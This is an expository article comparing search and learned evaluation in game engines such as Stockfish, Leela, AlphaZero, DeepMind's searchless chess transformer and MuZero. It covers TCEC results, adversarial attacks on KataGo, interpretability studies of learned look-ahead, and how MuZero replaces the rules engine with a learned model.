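| Stockfish 8 | about 70 million | AlphaZero match, 2017 |
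| AlphaZero | about 80,000 | AlphaZero match, 2017 |
| Stockfish without NNUE | about 100 million | cp4space, January 2021 |
| Stockfish with NNUE | about 50 million | cp4space, January 2021 |
| Leela Chess Zero | about 40,000 | cp4space, January 2021 |
| Stockfish 18 | over 500 million | highest-end hardware |

Hardware differs between the rows, so only programs from the same source are comparable. A program that searches more slowly can still be stronger. NNUE halved Stockfish's speed, but Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported in August 2020 that the new version won 24,193 of 60,000 games against the old one and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo. With eight threads and twice the time, the gain was about 89 Elo.

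In 2017, Silver and colleagues argued that large networks were better suited to Monte Carlo tree search than to minimax. A neural evaluation occasionally makes large errors, and they argued that averaging over many positions tends to cancel these, whereas minimax passes the most extreme value up to the root. The concern was reasonable, and the small trees in the previous section show how this can happen, but Stockfish's results since 2020 suggest that it isn't decisive. Checking tens of millions of positions a second, with captures played out before each evaluation, seems to keep enough of the errors from reaching the root.

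The rivalry between the designs has been close at times. Leela won seasons 15 and 17 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main contest for chess engines. In spring 2020 it also beat Stockfish 106–94 in a Chess.com final (Doggers, *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*). Stockfish adopted NNUE that August. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler, covering the next TCEC season in *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*, was surprised that the new version even defended better than the old one, because he had not expected a self-learning engine to be strong in defence.

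Stockfish has won every TCEC season since, usually with Leela as runner-up. In the final of Season 28, in 2025, Stockfish beat Leela 57.5–42.5, a margin of about 53 Elo. Leela missed the final of Season 29, played between January and April 2026. Stockfish won it 59–41 against Reckless, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Reckless is also an alpha-beta engine with an NNUE, so neither finalist used Monte Carlo tree search. The match had 64 decisive games out of 100, far more than top engines produce from the normal starting position, because the organisers choose unbalanced openings and each engine plays both sides of them. Leela runs on graphics cards and Stockfish on ordinary processors, so a match between them compares hardware budgets as well as programs. Stockfish 19 came out after the Season 29 final, so these results do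 not include its gain in strength.

### Are the rules human knowledge?

Stockfish no longer has a hand-written evaluation, but programmers still have to maintain its hand-written code for the rules of chess. Version 18 fixed a rare bug involving threefold repetition, en passant and pins, which together make FIDE's definition of a repeated position awkward to code.

The history of the evaluation function fits the argument of *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while, but that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He had two such methods in mind, search and learning. Chess was a main example. Many computer chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but massive search beat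 Kasparov in 1997. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with self-play learning added to the search.

Whether the lesson also counts against a hand-written rules engine depends on whether the rules of chess are human knowledge about a problem or the statement of the problem. There is a case for calling them knowledge. Silver and colleagues listed the rules under "domain knowledge", together with the typical number of legal moves, which they used to scale the noise in self-play. A method that needs such a list can't be applied directly to a problem where nobody has one.

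But the rules differ from an evaluation function in a way that matters for Sutton's argument. "A bishop is worth three pawns" is a guess at the answer to a calculation too large to carry out, so a network with enough data can guess better, and in Stockfish it did. "A bishop moves diagonally" is not a guess at anything. A network trained on the moves of bishops can at best learn the same fact, so more computation can't make it more accurate than the code. Self-play learning also needs the rules to determine who won each game. Sutton's own examples from chess and Go are programs with hand-written rules, and the essay does not hold this against them. For board games the better reading is that the rules define the problem. Where people have to work out the dynamics for themselves, a hand-written simulator is a theory that could be wrong, and the lesson applies to it with full force. (A learned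 model may also have advantages other than accuracy. MuZero's slight edge in Go is the main reason to take that possibility seriously.)

Stockfish's search still contains a lot of human knowledge, which is harder to reconcile with the lesson. Lombardo's list of standard techniques includes trying captures of valuable pieces by less valuable ones first, searching moves late in the move order less deeply unless they turn out well, and null-move pruning. Programmers thought of these rules of thumb and then tuned them through enormous numbers of test games, so they are partly a product of computation. Threats and pairs of pawns are also human ideas about what matters in a position, although the network learns how much weight to give them. In Leela, the policy network does most of the guiding of the search. So far Stockfish, with its hand-made search, has come out ahead.

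### Good search with a weak evaluation

Exact rules and a capable search are not enough to make a program strong. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually broad test of this. The team's system used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, to write and repeatedly improve C++ code. The code consisted of a general version of Monte Carlo tree search, shared by all games, and heuristics for each game that estimated which moves were good and how valuable positions were. These heuristics were fairly elaborate. The chess ones, for example, scored piece placement and king safety. The team also trained small neural networks for the same games by reinforcement learning.

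They then played these agents against specialised engines at three levels of difficulty. The agents ran between 100 and 1,600 simulations a move with exact rules. At the lowest level, Stockfish played at its weakest skill setting and examined 1,000 positions a move, about as many as the agents did. Each pairing played at least 100 games, with each side starting half of them. The scores below are the lowest and highest across the simulation budgets, each averaged over five separate runs of the system. A draw counts as half a win.

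| Game and engine (lowest level) | Search with evolved heuristics | Search with small network |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Stockfish | 4.7–6.7% | 0–0.2% |
| Checkers, Kingsrow | 0–1.1% | 0.1–0.5% |
| Othello, Egaroucid | 32.2–40.6% | 0.5–2.7% |
| Gomoku (five in a row), Gomoku engine | 0.4–3.6% | 0% |
| Shogi, YaneuraOu | 0–0.1% | 0% |
| Hex 13×13, KataHex | 0% | 0% |
| Go 9×9, KataGo | 1.2–9.6% | 0.1–0.2% |
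| Go 13×13, KataGo | 0.1–2.2% | 0.9–1.9% |

No agent won or drew a game against the two stronger levels of Stockfish. Kingsrow did not lose a game at any level, so the 1.1% in checkers came entirely from draws. Othello was the exception, but only against the lowest level of Egaroucid, where one run scored 86% with 1,600 simulations. Every run scored zero against the next level. In Hex, KataHex used a single visit at its lowest level, so it chose its moves from the network without looking ahead, and it still won every game against agents that searched.

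The engines in these matches also have better search and, in checkers, exact endgame databases, so the results don't isolate the effect of the evaluation. The networks were also deliberately small, much smaller than AlphaZero's. The comparisons among the agents isolate the evaluation better because both sides had the same rules and search. In Gomoku, the heuristics beat the small network in every game. In chess, the network scored between 9% and 19% against the heuristics.

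Li and colleagues also traced some failures to particular evaluations. The small chess network gave nearly the same value to all quiet positions. When every Q in the PUCT formula is about equal, the simulations follow the network's probabilities, and the search chooses the move the network would have played without it. Every match between the network with search and the same network without it finished at exactly 50%, through draws by repetition. In Othello, one run's heuristics pushed most values close to the maximum or minimum, so the search could no longer distinguish good positions from very good ones. That run scored 36.5% with 100 simulations and 0% with 800 or more. In chess, one set of heuristics discounted winning positions heavily as the fifty-move rule approached. With 800 simulations it scored only 33% against itself without search, because looking further ahead brought more of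 these mistaken discounts into the search.

Improving the search had less effect once a decent neural network guided it. With heuristics, the evolved search ranked above standard PUCT in about 65% of 50 games. With neural networks, it did so in 53% (±8 percentage points) of 17 games, which is not a detectable difference from standard PUCT.

### Blind spots in strong evaluations

Strong evaluation functions have gaps, and more search does not reliably fill them. Monroe and Chalmers describe a computer championship game, played by 2024, in which Leela, in a lost position, set up a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still scored its own position at +7, where +3 already means a near-certain win. Its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, and the game was drawn. The evaluation function scored every position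 the search reached as winning, and the fifty-move draw that would have contradicted it was too far ahead for the search to reach. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better, partly because it corrects its evaluations using patterns found during the search.

Researchers deliberately looked for such a gap in Go. KataGo is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method and plays far above the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. An early version won by getting KataGo to pass while stray enemy stones still stood in KataGo's territory. Under the strict scoring rules used for computer Go, those stones cost KataGo the game. Go players reasonably objected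 that human players would have agreed the stones were dead and awarded KataGo the win.

The team's later attack does not depend on scoring. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small living group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a large ring, and then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until the capture is unavoidable. The attack won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and it still won most games when KataGo used ten million visits a move. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in early 2023 without computer help during play. The adversary itself is not a good Go player. Its early version lost to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat, so no single Elo scale can fit all these results.

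KataGo's error here was in judging the position many moves before the capture. Its rules engine worked correctly. In Go, a connected group is captured when it has no empty neighbouring points left, and the code counts those points exactly. KataGo also gives its network an exact marker for groups with three or fewer. Li and colleagues describe how such an error can happen with the PUCT formula. A network may assign almost no probability to a sharp refutation that was rare in its self-play games, and the search then needs an impractical number of simulations to try it. KataGo's value network made this worse by rating the doomed positions as nearly won, so nothing in its ratings directed the search to other moves.

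KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. The new adversaries won 91% of games against the KataGo network trained on such positions and 81% against a version that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining. The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, on the suspicion that convolutions, which pass information between neighbouring points, miscount around a ring. The new adversaries won 78% of games against the transformer. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring.

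## What is lost when the search is removed

Search is worth hundreds of rating points in ordinary play, although more search did not protect KataGo from the ring attack. Researchers measure the contribution of search by removing it, so that the program runs its network once on the current position, or once for each legal move, and plays the move the network rates highest.

### DeepMind's chess transformer

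In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues made the best-known attempt to do without search. They extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, then used Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in each position, at 50 milliseconds per move. They released the resulting 15.3 billion scored moves as ChessBench and trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to reproduce the scores.

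Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The team converted a score of c centipawns into a percentage chance of winning with the formula

W = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

A lead of one pawn becomes a 59% chance of winning, and a lead of three pawns becomes 75%. The range from 0 to 100 is divided into 128 equal bins, and the network learns to predict the right bin for a given position and move. During a game, a move's score is the average of the bins, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

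In 2024 the largest network played the full solution to 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles. Only 1.3% of those puzzles start from a position in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the result. The network was still weaker than the Stockfish setting that had labelled its training data. In the team's own tournament the network was rated 2299 and that Stockfish setting 2711, a difference at which the network should score about 9 points in 100 games.

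### What 400 simulations add

The same 2024 tournament included AlphaZero and Leela, each playing in three ways: with the move the policy network rated highest, with the move the value network rated highest after trying every legal move, and with Monte Carlo tree search. Each pair of programs played 400 games. The team measured the times separately, on 1,000 opening positions.

| Program | How it chose a move | Tournament Elo | Time per move |
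|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy network | 1777 | 4.5 ms |
| AlphaZero | Value network on every legal move | 1992 | 127 ms |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 293 ms |
| Leela | Policy network | 2292 | 4.3 ms |
| Leela | Value network on every legal move | 2418 | 117 ms |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 116 ms |
| DeepMind transformer, 270 million parameters | Network on every legal move | 2299 | 57 ms |
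| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds of search | 2935 | 1,501 ms |

With 400 simulations, AlphaZero gained 478 points over its own value network and Leela gained 440. Under the Elo formula, the searching version should score about 94% and 93% against the same value network without the search. (Leela's search took no longer than scoring the legal moves once, probably because the value-only player evaluated them one at a time.)

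The value-network players already search one move deep, which added 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. Only the policy-network players have no look-ahead in their code. Compared with them, 400 simulations added 693 points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela.

The size of the gap depends on the opponents. On Lichess, where the opponents were mostly bots, Leela's value network reached a rating of 2318 in 2024 and Leela with 400 simulations reached 2620, a gap of 302. Each played fewer than 50 games there, so the tournament figures are more reliable.

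Puzzle scores show little of the strength lost without search. The DeepMind transformer solved 95.4% of puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, yet AlphaZero finished 171 points ahead in the tournament. A puzzle always contains a winning move, but most positions in a game do not, and a player can lose through small errors in those positions.

### Code behind the "searchless" player

DeepMind's program needs exact rules at every move. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues tested the network by letting it choose among all 1,968 moves in their notation, legal or not. The move it rated highest was legal in none of 1,000 opening positions and in 0.5% of positions from ordinary games. This failure is less serious than it seems, because the training scores came from Stockfish, which doesn't score illegal moves, so the network was never trained to rate them low.

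A version trained to predict Stockfish's best move learned the rules almost completely, and its top-ranked move was legal in 99.5% of ordinary positions. At that rate, a player with no legality check would make at least one illegal move in about 18% of 40-move games, if the errors are independent. In a 2024 comparison of small networks trained on equal amounts of data, this version was also 252 points weaker than the one that scored moves.

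Code also handles repetitions, which the network cannot predict. This matters more because the network tends to play aimlessly in won positions. The team labelled every forced mate as 100%, and the top bin starts at about 99.2%, which the formula above converts to a lead of 13 pawns, so a mate in one and a slow win with an extra queen and rook fall into the same bin. In one game against a human rated 2145, the smallest version could have forced mate in three with a knight check but gave a different knight check that led to mate in five. Either move wins, but the program has no record of its plan and may start another one on the next move. The longer this goes on, the more chances it has to blunder or allow a draw.

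"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" uses Stockfish to help its network finish won games. If the network gives its top five moves a win probability above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agrees, Stockfish chooses among them. The Lichess ratings of the "searchless" player therefore include help from an engine with exact rules and a deep search. Stockfish is used only in positions that are already won, so its effect on those ratings is probably modest.

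### The "grandmaster" label

Ruoss and colleagues called the 2024 rating of 2895 against humans grandmaster level, but noted that the claim held only against human opponents. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, use "master" instead. They point out that online ratings run well above tournament ratings for players of equal strength, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where a game lasts hours.

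The time control matters more for this network than for another player, because the network needs only a few hundredths of a second for a move and would choose the same move if it had an hour. A human grandmaster with an hour can look for the tactical mistakes that the network still makes. The 2895 rating also comes from only 174 games. It is good evidence that the network is very strong at blitz, but little evidence of how well it would do in slow chess.

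### Stronger networks since 2024

DeepMind's network was probably not the strongest of its kind even when it appeared. In 2024, Monroe and Chalmers rated the policy of their 243-million-parameter Leela transformer at 2347, and it used about a thirtieth as much arithmetic per move as DeepMind's network. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved on that with a 191-million-parameter network called Leela-CF. They fixed the DeepMind network's rating at its published 2299 and played 200 games between each pair of networks.

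| Network | How it chose a move | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 270 million parameters | Every legal move | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Leela, older convolutional network | Policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Leela-CF | Policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Leela-CF | Every legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |

Much of the improvement comes from fitting the network to the board. DeepMind's transformer takes the position as a line of 77 characters, so two squares on the same diagonal can be far apart in its input. Leela-CF treats the 64 squares as separate items and calculates, for each position, how strongly each square should influence every other. Leela-CF was trained on games that Leela had played with a search of 600 positions a move, so its policy network learned to approximate the results of a search.

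A better network still gains from search, but search narrows the difference between networks. Without search, Leela-CF's policy was 278 points ahead of the older network's. With full search, the lead was 105 to 112 points over 2,000 games at each of three time limits. The openings and opponents differed, so the comparison is rough. Leela with the new networks beat Stockfish in the final of TCEC Cup 11 and won two Swiss tournaments, although Stockfish kept winning the championship's main seasons.

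Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a Leela network for play without search. They trained it through self-play for 2,000 steps, with every move chosen from a single pass through the network. Their best version gained 17 ± 8 Elo, which is probably a little high because they picked that version from many runs. Another version, trained on puzzle solutions, raised its puzzle score from 93.9% to 96.8% but lost 258 Elo. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor substitute for games when judging a player that doesn't search.

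In tests, a single pass through the network failed more often on longer mates. The original network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% in three and 58.0% in five. In 71% of the puzzle positions where it chose a wrong move, the right one was its second choice. Even a small search would try that move and examine the positions that follow.

The weaker the network, the more a shallow search can help. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that searching three half-moves deep added about 310 Elo to the chess model ChessLFM but took about 30 times as long per move. In the same tests, DeepMind's 136-million-parameter network rated higher than its 270-million-parameter one (2584 against 2505), the reverse of the original order. Differences of this size between networks playing without search evidently depend on the opponents.

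### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays well in one pass might be recognising patterns or doing some look-ahead of its own. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of look-ahead in a Leela policy network with 109 million parameters. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker Leela network did not, which makes simple pattern recognition a less likely explanation.

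In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4. If Leela's network looks ahead, it should hold information about h4 before it chooses the knight move. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square, so the researchers could test this. They altered the position slightly, ran the network on it, and copied the numbers for a single square into the network's run on the original board.

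In the tenth layer, copying the numbers for the square of White's next move, h4 in this example, lowered the odds of the correct first move by enough, on average, to take a 50% probability down to 13%. The largest effect from an unrelated square was less than a third of that, measured in log-odds. The team also found one attention head that passes information from the later move's square back to the earlier move's square. A small classifier trained on the network's internal numbers predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

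These 2024 results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, but the puzzles were selected to require it, and the effects were weaker when Black's reply landed on a different square from White's first move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh half-moves. The signal for the seventh was weak, and the results varied a great deal with the type of position. Cruz also found signs that the network considers more than one line, since damaging the squares of one winning line often made it choose the other.

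A network that looks ahead may still not use what it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the same Leela network would have chosen after each of its layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move and the final output did not. The correct moves were mostly sacrifices, which the network mostly replaced with quiet, safe moves. When the researchers weakened the network's preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

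A very small search would have corrected nearly all of these errors. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it played. Search can therefore recover knowledge that the network has but fails to use. Without search, a network can miss even the simplest tactics. In one position from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Leela's BT4 network gave 28.8% to a mate in one and 35.8% to a pawn capture. A search one move deep would find the mate.

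Learned look-ahead also uses a fixed amount of computation. The network applies the same number of layers to a quiet position as to a mate in ten, while a search can run longer when a position is difficult.

### Paying in training instead of search

A larger training run can partly replace search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training can substitute for search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and tested them on the largest board with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move.

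In Jones's 2021 tests, ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much in search at the same playing strength. This held even when the search was cut to one position, which means using the network alone. At that rate, replacing a 400-position search would take roughly 160 times as much training. Training is done once but search is repeated on every move, so the exchange makes sense for a program that will play an enormous number of games. Jones suggests that extra training doesn't replace even more search because search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

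It is unclear whether the rate carries over to chess. The best Hex networks reached perfect play on the 9×9 board after about three hours of training on one graphics card. Chess networks are far from perfect play, and the large gaps in strength between raw networks and search in 2024 suggest that a top chess engine would be much weaker without search.

### When playing without search is the better choice

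Playing without search can make sense when computation per move is tightly limited. Leela's policy network needed 4.3 milliseconds in the 2024 tests, and a server can run many games through such a network at once. A good network without search can also beat a worse one that searches. In the *CHSM8* tests, two models that used one pass per move were 50 to 70 Elo ahead of ChessLFM with its search.

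Removing the search saves computation only when the alternative is a search with the same large network. One pass of Leela-CF takes 7.6 billion operations, enough for hundreds of thousands of evaluations by a network like Stockfish's of 2020, not counting the operations needed to update its inputs and run the search. On an ordinary processor, a small network with exact rules and alpha-beta search is likely to be a better use of the same number of operations.

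Learned models have a stronger case when the goal is to imitate people. A program meant to play like a club player has to predict that player's likely move, mistakes included, rather than find the best one. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, reports that a Stockfish limited to a player's rating chose the same move as the human only 24–40% of the time. Three networks did much better on 28,000 positions from blitz games played in September 2026. Allie 2.0 matched the human move in 57.5% of them, and Maia-3 and Marcus's own Chessbook-1 each matched it in 57.3%, a statistical tie.

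Search adds little when predicting human moves. Monroe and colleagues, who built Maia-3, tested it against the earlier version of Allie on 884,049 positions. Allie matched 55.7% of human moves without search and 55.9% with it, while Maia-3 matched 57.1% in a single pass with less than a quarter of the parameters. Information about the player helped more. Giving a small version of Maia-3 the seven previous positions raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, although those positions hardly ever change the best move.

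A model can predict moves well and still be an unrealistic opponent. Marcus notes that a model which gives blunders a 5% probability on every move will blunder about twice in a 40-move game, however good its other predictions are. On Marcus's 0 to 100 scale for matching a player's strength, Chessbook-1 scored 81, Maia-3 scored 56, and Allie 2.0 scored 48. Marcus designed both the test and Chessbook-1, but the test does measure something that move-matching accuracy misses.

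## MuZero: searching with a learned model instead of the rules

MuZero uses look-ahead search, unlike the chess networks in the previous section, which kept only the rules engine. Inside the search tree, a neural network replaces the rules engine and predicts the effect of each move. DeepMind described the program in November 2019 and published the final version of the paper in December 2020. MuZero is the strongest counterexample to the view that exact rules make a program play better, because it searches almost exactly as AlphaZero does and reached the same strength.

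### Three functions in place of a board

MuZero's network has three parts. The representation function h turns the position on the real board into a hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a move and returns the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities p and an expected result v, which is the job of AlphaZero's whole network. In symbols, with a_k as the k-th move of an imagined line:

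s_0 = h(recent boards), s_k = g(s_(k−1), a_k), (p_k, v_k) = f(s_k)

The dynamics function can also predict a reward, meaning the points a move scores, which matters in video games. In board games the only reward is the final result, so the team left reward prediction out of the training.

In chess, the hidden state is an 8×8 grid with 256 numbers for each square, or 16,384 in all. The design doesn't require the numbers for a square to describe the piece on it. The program encodes each move for the dynamics function g as eight more 8×8 grids. One marks the square the piece leaves, two describe the square it goes to, and five give the type of promotion, if any.

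Schrittwieser and colleagues gave h the last eight boards in Go and shogi, as in AlphaZero, but the last hundred in chess so that the network could predict draws correctly, since the fifty-move rule spans a hundred half-moves. The network receives no new boards during a search, so at positions beyond the starting one, the hidden state has to carry whatever the network needs from that history.

### Training on five moves at a time

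The training data come from self-play on a real board. The training program picks a position at random from the most recent million games and runs h on it. It then applies g five times in a row, using the moves that the players actually made, and runs f on all six hidden states. For board games, training reduces

Σ (k = 0 to 5) [ (z − v_k)² − Σ π_k(a) log p_k(a) ]

plus a small penalty on large weights. This is AlphaZero's loss, added up over the present position and five imagined steps. As before, z is the actual result, and π_k comes from the program's search of the real position k moves later.

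Suppose White went on to win, so z is 1, and the six predictions for White are 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The value part of the loss is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.47. A poor value at step 4 may come from errors that g has introduced into the hidden state by then, so training has to change g as well as f to reduce the later terms, and g learns what moves do through these changes.

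No term in the loss compares a hidden state with the board. If the network can predict good moves and results without keeping track of a blocked pawn in the corner, training does not penalise it for losing the pawn. (How accurate the hidden states turn out to be is a matter for the next section.)

### One simulation

At the start of a search, MuZero runs h once on the real board to get s_0, and f once to get the first move probabilities. Each simulation then walks down the tree, choosing moves with a version of the PUCT formula. Suppose it chooses a knight move, a reply, and then a bishop move that no earlier simulation has tried at that point. MuZero stored the hidden states after the first two moves when it first reached them, so it looks them up. For the bishop move, it runs g once, which gives s_3, and f once, which gives move probabilities and a value of, say, 0.2 for White. It adds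 s_3 to the tree and updates the averages as AlphaZero does.

A search of 800 simulations therefore needs one run of h and at most 800 runs of g. The program never uses the rules engine below the root, the position where the search starts.

### Where AlphaZero uses the rules in its tree

| Use of the rules | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Making a move | The rules engine produces the exact next position | g produces a new hidden state |
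| Legal moves | Code removes illegal moves at every position in the tree | Code removes them at the root only; below it, the search relies on the learned probabilities |
| End of the game | The search stops and uses the exact result | The search doesn't stop; f always supplies the value |

Below the root, MuZero's search can try an illegal move, such as moving a pinned knight. The model then returns a hidden state for a position that can't occur and a value that was never checked in training. The harm is limited because self-play games contain only legal moves, so the network quickly learns to give illegal ones almost no probability. The PUCT formula rarely explores moves with tiny probabilities, which can make the search miss a strong sacrifice but here keeps it away from illegal moves. It also steers the search away from legal but unfamiliar moves, for which *What model does MuZero learn?*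 (He, Moerland and Oliehoek, 2023) found the learned model less accurate.

When AlphaZero's search reaches a checkmate, every simulation that goes there returns exactly 1 for the winner. MuZero gets an estimate from f instead, perhaps 0.97, and the next simulation may continue with a "reply" by the player who has just been mated. To handle this, MuZero's training treats finished games as absorbing states, so the game stays finished with the same result whatever move follows. If the program samples a position three half-moves before a mate, steps 4 and 5 of the unrolling go past the end of the game, and the network should keep predicting the same winner.

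Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined how well MuZero searches with its learned model in Gomoku, using a small MuZero they had trained themselves. They added a network that turns hidden states back into boards so they could see what was in the search tree. The tree contained stones placed on occupied points and moves made after the game was over. In one line, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the value still correctly favoured Black. They then ran the model up to 100 steps past the end of 500 games. The values stayed accurate for about 10 steps, twice as many as the model was unrolled in training, and then got worse. Positions past the end took up more of the tree as the game neared its finish and as the number of simulations grew, so a very large search spends much of its computation on games that are already over.

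### The rules that stay outside

MuZero still depends on the game rules, so the abstract of the 2019 paper overstates the case when it describes MuZero as playing "without any knowledge of the game rules". Besides masking illegal moves at the root, code makes the chosen move on the real board, detects when the game has ended and records who won. That record supplies the z in the loss, which MuZero needs in order to learn. The design also assumes a board of the right size and a fixed list of conceivable moves.

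Cristian Garcia described the difference more accurately in *MuZero beats AlphaZero* (Yan, 2019), a thread on the Leela Chess Zero forum. He pointed out that AlphaZero's network doesn't contain the rules either; only the game engine used by its search does, and MuZero learns that engine.

MuZero masks illegal moves at the root of its search, so it can't play one in a game, however bad its model is. Its results therefore don't measure how often the learned model would choose an illegal move, and they don't show that a program could do without a rules engine altogether.

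### Results against AlphaZero

In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with both programs using 800 simulations a move. MuZero used a smaller network at each node of the tree. Its networks h and g each had 16 residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them), while AlphaZero's network had 20. Leaving out the small final layers, MuZero ran 801 × 16 = 12,816 blocks for the root and 800 simulations, a fifth fewer than AlphaZero's 801 × 20 = 16,020. MuZero has more weights in total because h and g are separate networks.

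It is uncertain why MuZero did better in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the hidden state stores useful computation. Each run of g builds on the previous runs, whereas AlphaZero's network starts from scratch on every position. In the forum thread, Warren D. Smith suggested that MuZero gained from having to learn which moves are legal. To do so, a network has to detect when a recapture would repeat the position (the *ko* rule) and perhaps count a group's empty neighbouring points, and both are useful for playing well. AlphaZero's code worked out the legal moves, so its network did not have to learn this. Smith thought there was less to gain in chess, because AlphaZero's input already included facts such as castling rights. The two explanations are guesses and could both be right.

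Surprisingly, the learned model kept pace with the exact rules in long searches of Go positions, even though the tree grew past anything it had seen in training. The team had trained both networks with 800 simulations a move, which took about 0.1 seconds. In the 2019 tests, they gave both programs up to 10 seconds, or roughly 80,000 simulations at the same speed. In *MuZero*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) extended the range to 50 seconds and reported a gain of more than 1,000 Elo over 0.1 seconds, with a curve almost identical to AlphaZero's. A lead of 1,000 Elo means an expected score of 99.7%. In Atari video games, the gains in 2019 levelled off at around 100 simulations.

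The much smaller 2024 models of Guei and colleagues also got stronger with more simulations in both 9×9 Go and Gomoku. In these games, a search of 400 simulations reached an average depth of about 15 moves, three times as far as the models were unrolled in training.

This is about as clean a test as the field has. The two programs used the same or nearly the same search, number of simulations and type of network, and the one with exact rules had no advantage. That seems hard to reconcile with the view that a search needs exact rules to play at a superhuman level.

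### How far the result reaches

The comparison at long thinking times covered only Go. Plaat calls Go a static game and chess a dynamic one, in which tactics matter more and a player can lose suddenly in the middle of the game. One overlooked reply can lose a chess game, whereas the rest of the board often still decides a Go game after a learned model misjudges one line. MuZero matched AlphaZero in shogi, which is even more dynamic than chess, and this is some evidence against the concern. But the chess and shogi results come from searches of 800 simulations. The comparison still lacks a test of chess at ten seconds a move or more, where the search goes much deeper and the program with the exact rules can prove mates.

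MuZero's opponent was also AlphaZero, not a current engine. To place the programs on a rating scale, Schrittwieser and colleagues used baseline players (Stockfish, the shogi engine Elmo and AlphaZero) with only 100 milliseconds a move. Stockfish has improved a great deal since 2019. Its closest rival of AlphaZero's type has been Leela, which uses the exact rules and has a much better network than AlphaZero had. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026) lists Leela's scores in the six finals it lost to Stockfish from Season 23 to Season 28: 41.5, 48, 48, 43, 41.5 and 42.5 out of 100. The average of 44 corresponds to a deficit of about 41 Elo, so a MuZero version of Leela that played exactly as well as the original would probably still lose to Stockfish. By matching AlphaZero, MuZero showed that a learned model can replace the rules within one design, but that design is no longer the strongest in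 chess.

Training also took a lot of computation. For each board game, the team used 1,000 of Google's AI chips for self-play and 16 for training, and the network learned from a million batches of 2,048 sampled positions. Most of this would have been necessary even if MuZero had been given the rules, because AlphaZero, which was given them, also took an enormous amount of computation to train. To measure how much more training is needed to learn the rules, one has to train both kinds of program on the same number of games and compare them while they are still improving.

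### Smaller comparisons by other teams

Two open-source projects did roughly this in 2023. *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) trained AlphaZero and MuZero on 600,000 self-play games each, in 9×9 Go and 8×8 Othello. All the networks had only three residual blocks, instead of 16 or 20. The team also tested the Gumbel versions of both algorithms, which change how the search picks moves at the root so that training works with very few simulations. In the final strength tests, every program used 400 simulations a move.

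| Game | Simulations per move in training | Stronger program |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 200 | About equal |
| 9×9 Go | 16 (Gumbel) | MuZero |
| 9×9 Go | 2 (Gumbel) | AlphaZero |
| Othello | 200 | AlphaZero, by a clear margin |
| Othello | 16 and 2 (Gumbel) | AlphaZero, generally |

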